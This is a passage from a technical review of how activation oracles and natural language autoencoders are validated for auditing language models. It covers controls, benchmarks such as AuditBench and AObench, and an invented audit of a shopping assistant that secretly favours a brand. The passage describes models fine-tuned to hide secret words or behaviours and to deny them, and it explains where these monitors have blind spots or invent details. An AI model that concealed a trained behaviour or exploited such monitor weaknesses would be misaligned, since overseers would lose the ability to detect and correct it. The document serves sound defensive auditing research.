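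The base oracle's 94% for hints lowers the chance from 50% to about 6%. The 71% for oracles trained on models for other words lowers it to 22%, and the 35% for the oracle trained on the model for the same word lowers it only to 39%. Some targets were trained only to play the game and refuse demands for the word. When they refused, no oracle ever named the word, so s is 0 and the chance stays at 50%.

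The value of s for a positive control may not apply to the real secret. An auditor could plant "moon" in a copy of the target, confirm that the oracle finds it, and still miss "leaf". Jo argues that a negative result needs a positive control for each wording of the query. Because of the blind spots, it may also need one for each concept, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't create a control for it.

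Researchers usually train an oracle on activations from the model they want to inspect or from its direct ancestor. If that model already has a hidden behavior that leaves a constant trace in its activations, the oracle may learn to ignore that trace. An oracle trained on a version of the model from before the suspected behavior could have appeared is safer. Bauer and colleagues list training on activations from fine-tuned models as a promising way to improve comparisons between models, but the risk of blind spots is a reason to test such oracles against a base oracle first.

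These results come from one model, five nouns and one question, "What is the secret word in this text?". If the word remains inside the oracle, a different question might get the oracle to output it, but Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this.

### Variety in the training questions

If narrow training causes a decoder's faults, training on more varied questions might make it less sensitive to wording, but so far researchers have mostly measured whether variety improves accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues compared progressively broader training mixes on twelve combinations of model and test, and the broadest mix gave the best result in ten. Because that mix also had the most examples, they ran a second comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each mix. Adding a task of predicting nearby tokens improved most results, even though the mix then contained fewer questions. Training on the full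 million examples gave better results than training on 400,000.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also reports better answers as the training set grew from 200,000 to 951,000 questions and answers, but the variety of the data increased along with its quantity.

A decoder can become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to wording. For example, its accuracy could rise by 10 points on every paraphrase, leaving the gap between the best and worst unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues reported results for only the better of two queries on each secret-keeping task, so their scores don't show whether broader training narrowed that gap. They did find that a decoder trained only on LatentQA was more sensitive to the learning rate, though this is separate from sensitivity to how an auditor words a question. The decoder's accuracy at identifying the user's gender was 91% with the best learning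 rate and 65% with the next best.

A training set can vary by containing many different questions, or many phrasings of the same question with the same answer. Only the second kind of variety directly trains a decoder to ignore wording. The original yes/no data already had many phrasings per template, yet rewording still shifted the oracle's yes/no accuracy. Bauer and colleagues don't report whether their new questions reduced that shift.

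A proper test would train two oracles on the same activations and the same number of examples, one with a single phrasing of each question and the other with many, then compare them on phrasings neither had seen. It would need to measure accuracy as well as the flip share.

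## Decoders trained to describe activations without a question

Researchers can train a decoder that takes no question, rather than training one to handle many wordings. A natural language autoencoder receives an activation and writes a description of it, so an auditor doesn't need to word a query.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that describing activations without a question can make a finding more convincing. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and descriptions of its activations referred to Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. If an activation oracle had been asked whether the user was Russian, the question itself could have prompted a "yes". The autoencoder was given no question, and its descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations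 of foreign-language prompts with untranslated replies.

Wording still plays a part elsewhere. The decoder runs on a fixed prompt and learns to write from summaries generated with another prompt. A person or a model then has to interpret each description.

### Description, reconstruction and reward

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually about two thirds of the way up, and the code is English text.

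The decoder starts as a copy of the target. The researchers prompt it for four or five text snippets describing the "semantic content" of a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder, which their code overwrites with h, rescaled to a set length. The decoder then samples a description z. A second copy of the target, the reconstructor, runs only up to the layer that h came from. It receives z inside its own fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor never receives h, so z is its only source of information about h.

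The error is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction,

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²],

where E is an average over activations and sampled descriptions. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L/V,

where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

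The decoder's reward is the negative of the error, and training reinforces those of several sampled descriptions that have below-average error. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the decoder's writing close to its initial style.

That initial style comes from a supervised warm start. Plain copies of the target model wrote nonsense when used as decoders, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The decoder learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some decoders drifted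 into garbled text while their FVE rose.

### What a low error shows about a description

A low reconstruction error shows that a description helps this particular reconstructor reconstruct the activation, but the description can still be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a short proof. Suppose the decoder swapped "trademark" and "copyright" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader. The same argument works for any consistent change of vocabulary, so no error, however low, guarantees that people will understand the descriptions correctly.

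Existing autoencoders don't seem to depend much on a private code of this kind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly.

Descriptions in ordinary English can still be false. The monitorability paper cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who gave one autoencoder a warm start on implausible descriptions. Its final FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. The standard autoencoder's share had itself fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The choice of warm-start text therefore changed the plausibility of the claims about tenfold while barely changing the reconstruction error.

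Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction rewards a description for picking out an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second would not increase the reconstruction error. Replacing the second part with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the error only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

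The example is idealized, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that descriptions can capture something that affects behavior. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description of its activation indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had requested.

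Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from the intervention and not from the reconstruction error. They also point out that the second result is compatible with several readings, since the activation might represent a belief about rewards, the instruction itself or a leaning towards certain outputs. They seem right on both points, but the experiments rule out the stronger claim that the descriptions have no connection to the model's behavior.

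Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide to when training should stop. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on activations from Qwen3-8B. Scores on all the tests rose sharply over the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a math problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation may displace those an auditor would want.

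### Invented details and recurring claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had read. Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about level during training.

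The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, since a related false claim still helps it find the right region. True claims would then help most because they are usually the closest.

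Repetition is a more practical guide to whether a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Sampling ten descriptions of a single activation would instead mainly measure how consistent the decoder is. But neighboring activations share most of their context, so a decoder could repeat the same wrong guess from that context. The researchers checked only claims about the text, and it is uncertain whether repetition is as good a sign for claims about the model's intentions.

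Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary decoder wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate and slightly vaguer, with vagueness rising from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The judge is instructed not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because nobody can check them. The training therefore directly improves only claims that an auditor could check against the transcript, and any improvement in claims about the inner state has to come from generalization.

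### Descriptions compared with 32 direct questions

If descriptions contain only what a model would report when asked, an auditor could ask the model instead. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions contain more than that, using three things that Qwen3-8B might infer from a text but isn't good at stating: the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

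They then asked Qwen3-8B for each attribute in 32 phrasings, giving it either the text itself or only an autoencoder's descriptions of activations from four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with one direct question, which might have been badly worded.

However, this result doesn't show that the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it read the text than Qwen3-8B was with either source, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would do better on these questions without the autoencoder. The decoder's warm start also used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have trained it to draw conclusions that Qwen3-8B doesn't draw by itself. Qwen3-8B also had eight sampled descriptions for each point, or 32 to 64 per text, which gave it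 many chances to find a useful clue.

### Finding the true account among close alternatives

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether descriptions help a reader reject statements that are nearly right. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, changing one or two claims. A judge model then had to pick the true account using only a description of one activation from near the end of the conversation. In an easier test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

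Some false versions are easy to spot without any evidence, so the study also gives the judge a description from the wrong conversation. That score takes the place of the guessing rate in the correction used earlier for Jo's results, and the study calls the corrected score a gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. These are the gains for every kind of description:

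| Source of the description | Picking the right conversation | Picking the true account |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| Autoencoder, Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma-3-12B, layer 32 | 60% | 19% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma-3-12B, layer 24 | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma-3-12B | 21% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, a judge that read the transcript instead had a gain of 99.7% on the true accounts. The descriptions thus conveyed what a conversation was about but lost most of the details that separate a true account from a false one.

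The oracle received the same request every time, "Describe this text.", and never saw the accounts. At layer 32, which the autoencoder also reads, the oracle's gain was 19% (95% interval 11% to 26%) and the autoencoder's was 26% (18% to 34%). These intervals overlap too much to say that the autoencoder is better. The oracle was also at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on that request or on layer 32. A specific question about the disputed claim might have worked better, but it would also have given the oracle information it could use to guess the answer.

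The two decoders often reported different things about the same activation. A judge found that 71% of the concepts in the oracle's answers had no support in the autoencoder's descriptions, and 84% of the concepts in the descriptions had no support in the answers. In the first examples that the study's author inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the autoencoder described the format and plan of the coming reply. Without a question, a decoder's training determines which aspect of an activation it describes.

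Omissions in a description can matter more than errors. In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. The study also ran them without the hint to determine whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe on activations from just before the answer could partly distinguish cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it had not, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma-3-12B. But none of the descriptions of activations at that point, 465 for Qwen2.5-7B and 630 for Gemma-3-12B, mentioned a hint. When the decoder for Qwen2.5-7B read the activation at the hint's last token, its descriptions reflected the hint, whether or not the hint had affected the answer.

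Bazzani and Mossing had similar difficulty with hints on Qwen3-8B, where neither longer training nor changes to the method helped after the first 100 steps. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe results make this less likely as a general explanation, although they come from different models and a different task.

### Fine-tuned target models

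Secret words provide a clearer test because the answer isn't in the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders for four open-weight models, without further training, to copies of those models that had learned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompt text was identical across copies, which rules out text inversion. The descriptions contained the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

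*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* subtracts the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and has the decoder describe the result. This recovered the secret word for most of the 20 fine-tuned copies of each model. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where activations cannot depend on what the user writes, so an auditor doesn't have to write a prompt for the target or a query for the decoder.

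A decoder trained on whole activations might not handle a difference between two of them sensibly, so the same paper tests it on word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to …", the decoder describes the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". Across about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of descriptions at the word's own position contained the expected fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted one. The expected word still appeared 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the third word alone had never produced it. However, these analogies involve only single, familiar words. For models changed more broadly by fine-tuning on bad advice, describing differences worked less well than the best existing methods for comparing models.

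### Where wording choices reappear

The warm-start prompt determines much of a description's form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness", since it has Claude imagine another model's thoughts, and that this introduces unknown biases. The prompt also requires the last item in each summary to describe the very end of the text. Bazzani and Mossing used their own warm start, with two or three features per summary. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the descriptions they print still end with a paragraph that begins "Final token". A decoder that does this uses part of every description on the last token, even when an auditor wants to know about something else.

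The decoder's fixed prompt is a query that the auditor can't change. In the notation used earlier, a description is a draw from P(z | q₀, h), where q₀ is the fixed prompt. Fixing q₀ prevents answers from changing with the wording, but it doesn't remove the default answer for q₀. For instance, a request for four or five snippets encourages the decoder to write that many even if the activation supports only two.

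A question also returns when someone interprets the description. If j is the question put to the reader, the probability of a conclusion y is

P(y | j, h) = Σ P(y | j, z) · P(z | q₀, h),

summed over all possible descriptions z. As with the text reconstructions of Zhao and colleagues, rewording j can change only this last step, so a researcher can save the descriptions and try other versions of j on them.

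Torrielli and colleagues show how much the judge's question can matter. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, and a judge answered one fixed yes/no question per dataset about whether each description concerned the threat under audit. On one dataset of prompt-injection attacks (text that tries to replace a model's instructions), the judge said "yes" 13 to 66 times more often inside the attack than outside it. On another, Tensor Trust, it said "yes" to 68% to 86% of descriptions, and more often outside the attack than inside. The target model in that dataset has instructions to protect an access code, and the judge said "yes" to descriptions of the model following those instructions.

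Similar choices affect the best-known findings about evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A grader model checked descriptions of 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any indicated awareness. It counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) as awareness, but not a reference to an "Indian chemistry exam format". Recognizing a benchmark's style isn't quite the same as believing one is being tested, and asking the grader a stricter question would give lower rates.

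Flagging a transcript when any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts from a model with no suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a rate of 4% on ordinary coding sessions and treat this as the approximate noise level. They recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. In their comparisons, the rates fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards awareness, as expected.

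In their auditing test, an AI agent had to discover why a model with a hidden motivation behaved oddly. Agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% when they had other tools. The researchers had added a clause to an earlier grading rubric so that evidence from the model's internals would count. The change was reasonable and applied to every agent, but the size of the autoencoder's advantage may depend partly on it.

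### Adding the question back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also took the autoencoder's decoder at four stages of its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA data to answer questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned only on the question-answering data. However, more autoencoder training didn't reliably help, and decoders first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens were often just as good and took less compute to train.

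When decoders were given a question again, their scores again depended on its wording. Simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One example compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which also suggests an answer. On one test, decoders trained on two or three million examples of token prediction ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

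The question-answering decoders also confidently invented explanations. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one instead explained why a brand name is easy to remember. The researchers think their small, narrow training set probably made both problems worse. They also found these inventions harder to recognize than those in descriptions written without a question, because a question gives the decoder a subject for a plausible answer.

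## Controls and benchmarks for validating a readout

A decoder's answer is evidence for a claim about the target if the decoder gives that answer more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | claim true) / P(answer | claim false).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the decoder outputs "yes" for 60% of models with such a loyalty and 20% of models without one, a "yes" triples the odds and raises the chance to 25%. If it outputs "yes" for 60% of the models in both groups, the chance stays at 10%, however fluent or confident the answer is.

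A positive control estimates how often the decoder says "yes" about a model that has a hidden loyalty. Most other controls concern how often it says "yes" about a model that has none, since default answers, recovered text and the decoder's own knowledge can each produce that error.

Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers publish how often a decoder invents details in claims that people can check, and treat that as the minimum rate for claims about the model's processing, which people mostly can't check. They concede that the rate may differ between the two kinds of claim, so even the minimum is an assumption. They would also require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and would not use the decoder's descriptions as the main check in an audit for deception.

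### AObench

Bauer and colleagues released the eleven tasks from their training experiments as AObench. They call it the first comprehensive evaluation suite for activation oracles and say it is a work in progress. They chose tasks that an ideal oracle should be able to do and tried to limit how much text inversion could help.

| Task | What the oracle has to do | Why the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
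| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers about identical tokens from different contexts | Both answers can be wrong |
| Hallucination | Avoid details that the context plainly doesn't support | Vague answers contain little to fault |
| Missing information | Notice that a problem lacks a key fact when the target hasn't noticed | The activations may not contain the answer |
| Sycophancy | Detect replies that tell users what they want to hear | A default "No" can hide the signal |
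| Secret word | Name the word that the target avoids | Fine-tuning may leave an unusually strong trace |
| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the target's system prompt | The oracle may recover the prompt's text |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the target's answer to an exam question if it had to stop reasoning and reply | The oracle may solve the question itself |
| Number prediction | Predict the numbers in an arithmetic equation | Recovering the equation's text may be enough |
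| Response specificity | Describe the target's reasoning concretely | A specific description can be false |
| Problem domain | Identify the subject of the text | A few recovered words are enough |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning | Nearby words may give it away |

Bauer and colleagues raise the problems with missing information and sycophancy. The other entries in the last column are inferences from how the tasks work. The name PersonaQA is confusing because the original dataset of that name is about fictional people, not system prompts.

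The activation-sensitivity test is the most direct check that an oracle uses the activations at all, and Bauer and colleagues single it out as particularly promising. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in two different contexts and checks whether the answers differ meaningfully. For example, the tokens might be "Wait, let me check", once in a geometry problem and once in a chess puzzle. The activations differ because the earlier text does, but an oracle that recognized the tokens and guessed from them alone would answer the same way both times.

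As with paraphrases, the test needs a comparison with repeated answers about the same activations. If answers differ for 70% of the pairs from different contexts and for 40% of the repeated pairs, the activations account for only the 30-point difference. An oracle could also pass with wrong answers, such as describing the geometry problem as cooking and the chess puzzle as tax law. In a stricter version, a judge sees both answers and both contexts and has to match them, with 50% expected from guessing.

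The oracle could pass even the stricter version by recovering words from the earlier text (text inversion), as it seems to have done in the edit experiment in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

### The judge's question is a second prompt

Several AObench scores depend on a language model that grades free-text answers. Bauer and colleagues warn that such judges are noisy, that several of their metrics are sensitive to phrasing, and that grading vagueness takes careful prompt design and manual checks. They recommend reading each new oracle's answers as well as running the benchmark.

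*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows how unreliable a small judge model can be. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose between two true accounts of the same conversation, it gave the first one an average probability of 69%, and it picked the same account in both orders only 28% of the time. Grading one account at a time didn't work either, because the judge rejected true accounts when the question was strict and, when it was looser, accepted an account of a time-traveling adventure for a conversation about reality-shifting. The study therefore kept a false account as a test item only if the judge preferred the true one in both orders. Larger judges may do better, but running the same check on them takes little compute.

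### AuditBench and the lack of a shared standard

The papers on these decoders don't share a validation standard. The monitorability study calls its protocol a first step towards a benchmark, and Li and colleagues call for new controlled evaluations. Among other things, they suggest collecting questions that the target and the decoder answer differently when both read the same text. If the decoder's answer changes when it receives the target's activations, the decoder may be reading the target's knowledge. They also suggest using facts that only one of the two models could have learned because their training data end at different dates.

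*AuditBench* measures whether a tool helps an auditor find a hidden behavior. Its main experiments use versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained further not to confess it. The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that can chat with the target and use one other tool. It ends by making ten guesses about the behavior and succeeds if any is right.

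With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools, which have another model write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 51.6–58.0%. Activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors, which made them one of the two strongest white-box tools. The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the targets had learned their behavior and learned to hide it. Averaged over five white-box tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned the behavior from documents about it and received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On targets that received the stronger kind, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

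The most striking result for oracles is on a target that is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with an oracle and 1 of 16 without one. But this target was one of the 12 that the researchers used to tune their tools, so the result may be too favorable. Two of the tools that write varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same target. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much another wording would have helped or hurt, because the oracle always receives the same query.

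### Choosing the best of several prompts

When a researcher tests several queries and reports the best score, that score is too high on average because the choice favors lucky results. Suppose two queries each have a true accuracy of 50% and a researcher tests each on 100 cases. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the better score averages about 53%. With 18 such queries, the best score averages about 59%. These figures assume that the queries succeed and fail independently. Queries about the same cases usually agree more often than independent queries would, which reduces the bias.

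Karvonen and colleagues avoided most of this bias on their secret-keeping tasks by using validation prompts to choose between their two queries. An auditor without labeled cases has to pick a query at random. If the two queries had true accuracies of 21% and 9%, that auditor would average 15%.

Other experiments in the same paper relied less on selection. To compare models before and after fine-tuning, the researchers used a single query and didn't try to improve it. On seven held-out classification datasets, they asked about each of 250 examples three times with randomly chosen phrasings. An average over random phrasings is a better guide to how an untested question of the same kind will perform than the score of a phrasing selected for its results.

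Researchers who use linear probes face the same problem when they choose a layer. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data and scores it on held-out data. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in text-only models, also avoids selection in its text-only baseline by fixing one configuration in advance instead of taking the best of eight. Picking the best would have inflated the baseline and made the probes' advantage look too small.

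### Counting any layer as correct

Patchscopes evaluations often select in a more generous way, after the answers are in, by accepting a right answer from any injection layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each case gets 32 tries. If each try has a 2% chance of containing the answer by luck, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98³² = 0.48.

A 1% chance per try would give 28%, and a 5% chance would give 81%.

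On the shuffled facts about fictional people, Li and colleagues got these scores with Patchscopes and with 32 text-only samples per question:

| Attribute | Patchscopes, any of 32 layers | Text only, any of 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The two methods score high and low on the same attributes. Li and colleagues say the text-only scores are slightly lower because the ordinary model gives longer answers. Sports and board games probably score highest because there are fewer common answers to guess from.

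The formula for independent tries would have overestimated the text-only baseline here, because repeated samples from one model tend to give the same answers. A single text-only attempt named the right sport 3% of the time. The formula gives 62% for 32 tries, but the actual figure was 19%. The better baseline is therefore a model without activations that gets the same number of tries. *AuditBench* is fair in this respect, because the agent gets ten guesses with or without the additional tool.

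Searching the output for a string can also count chance matches as successes. On the version of the dataset with invented words, Patchscopes scored one success with Ministral, but the matched string was part of a longer word.

### A procedure for checking a readout

The procedure below starts with the checks that can invalidate later ones. Most steps come from published studies, but combining them in this order is a proposal.

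| Step | Error it detects | Error it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the queries, settings and scoring in advance | Picking whatever gives the expected answer | A poor choice made in advance | Partly published |
| 2. Run a positive control for each wording | A query that can't recover an answer that is present | A blind spot for the real secret | Published |
| 3. Measure the default on neutral activations | A lean towards one answer whatever the target contains | A lean that only related topics trigger | Published |
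| 4. Swap or remove the activations | An answer that doesn't depend on the target | Dependence on an irrelevant difference between targets | Published |
| 5. Compare with a text-only model and a probe | An answer available from the text, or a signal that the decoder misses | Whether the target uses the information | Published |
| 6. Report the spread across paraphrases | An answer that depends on wording | An error that all the paraphrases share | Accuracies published, flip share proposed |
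| 7. Confirm by intervention or behavior | A claim that makes no difference to what the target does | Behavior that the tests don't trigger | Published |

**Fixing the rules in advance.** Jo set a pass mark before comparing queries, but fixing a full list of wordings before an audit remains a proposal. The scoring rule matters most for long answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* judges each claim in a description separately, so that one correct claim can't make up for several false ones. An auditor can still explore other queries later if new activations are available to test the findings.

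Positive controls and defaults show how far to trust a "no" and a "yes" under each wording. Because Bersia and Gaintseva found blind spots, it is better to plant more than one secret if time allows. An auditor who can list the possible answers can score each one, as Torrielli and colleagues recommend, and then subtract its default score.

A readout can be tested by swapping or removing the activations. Removing them is easiest, and *Current activation oracles are hard to use* does this in its test on censored topics. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains a decoder on randomly mismatched pairs of activations and answers to test whether the benefit of training depends on correct pairing.

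Replacing the target with another one reveals false positives that removing it can miss. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* counts how often the descriptions of each secret-word model mention the other models' words. Most wrong words were rare, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models with a different secret word. If the decoder mentioned the right word 90% of the time, finding "book" in a description would multiply the odds that it is the secret word by only 90/40, or 2.25, while finding a word with a 2% false-positive rate would multiply that word's odds by 45.

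**Text-only models and probes.** *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that if the transcript settles a question, neither the activation nor its description can contain more information about the answer than the transcript does. A decoder may still make that information easier to use. If a probe finds a difference between activations that the decoder misses, the decoder's "no" is weak evidence that the difference is absent.

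The text-only comparison can itself be faulty. *Autoregressive Mosaics* checks it by probing the target's input layer, which holds little beyond the words, so the probe shouldn't beat the text-only baseline. As expected, the probe explained 13.2% of the variance and the baseline 14.9%.

Paraphrases of a prompt are tested on the same cases, so a paired test is appropriate for comparing them. Li and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare methods, which counts only the cases where one method is right and the other is wrong. They tighten the significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

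In *AuditBench*, the agent treats a tool's output as a lead, then prompts the target model to see whether the suspected behavior appears. Intervening on activations can also confirm a claim, but it can create false evidence. When the researchers steered targets towards honesty, the targets often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Auditors should check for this by applying the same intervention to a model without the suspected behavior.

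### An invented audit

A company has hired a contractor to fine-tune its shopping assistant. An auditor suspects that the assistant now secretly favors one kitchen brand, K, although its replies to ordinary requests look normal.

The auditor first fixes the layer, the tokens, four yes/no wordings of the question, and 100 requests that name no brand, such as "Which kettle should I buy?" The score is the margin of "Yes" over "No".

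For the positive control, the auditor trains a copy of the original assistant to favor a different brand, L, and asks about L instead of K. Wordings A, B and C distinguish this copy from the original with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84. Wording D scores 0.58, below the pass mark of 0.75, so the auditor drops it and reports this.

The auditor next measures default margins on activations from the original assistant processing text on unrelated subjects. The medians are −3.0 for A, −1.2 for B and +0.4 for C. With a cutoff of zero, A would rarely produce a "yes" and C would produce one more than half the time, so the auditor sets each cutoff so that 5% of these neutral cases exceed it.

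For the swap, the auditor fine-tunes five control copies on ordinary shopping conversations with no planted preference. These are the shares of cases above the cutoff:

| Source of the activations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant, unrelated subjects | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Original assistant, shopping requests | 21% | 18% | 15% |
| Control copies, shopping requests (average) | 34% | 30% | 27% |
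| Suspected assistant, shopping requests | 62% | 55% | 48% |

The suspected assistant's result on wording A is 57 points above that of the neutral cases and 28 points above that of the control copies. The 29-point difference comes from the shopping topic and from fine-tuning in general.

The suspected assistant also scores higher than each of the five control copies. If it were an ordinary copy, it would still have a one in six chance of ranking first. The 100 requests can't reduce that chance, because they all go to the same assistant. The size of the gap is also evidence, but an auditor relying on rank alone would need 19 control copies to reduce the chance to one in 20.

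A text-only model then reads the requests and replies. It flags favoritism in 11% of the suspected assistant's replies and 10% of the control copies', so these replies don't explain the oracle's answers. A linear probe, fitted to distinguish the brand-L copy from the control copies, also gives the suspected assistant unusually high scores. This makes it less likely that the difference exists only in the oracle's answers, but both tools could be detecting the same side effect of the contractor's training.

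The excess over the control copies is 28, 25 and 21 points under the three remaining wordings. The oracle answers "yes" under all three wordings for 41 requests, "no" under all three for 28, and gives mixed answers for 31, a flip share of 31%. The overall difference therefore remains under all three wordings, but the answer about any single request often changes with the wording.

Finally, the auditor tests for the behavior itself with ten kinds of shopping request, such as gifts and purchases on a tight budget. The assistant recommends brand K for 30% of the gifts and for 8% to 10% of the other kinds. The highest of ten results could be due to chance, so the auditor repeats the test with 200 new gift requests. The assistant recommends K in 54 of them (27%), compared with 18 (9%) for a control copy.

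The assistant's replies now show that it promotes K for gifts, without relying on the oracle. If the assistant had shown no preference for K in any of the ten kinds of request, the auditor would have had only a suspicion. The assistant might respond to a trigger that the auditor hadn't tried, or brand K might just have appeared often in the contractor's training data.
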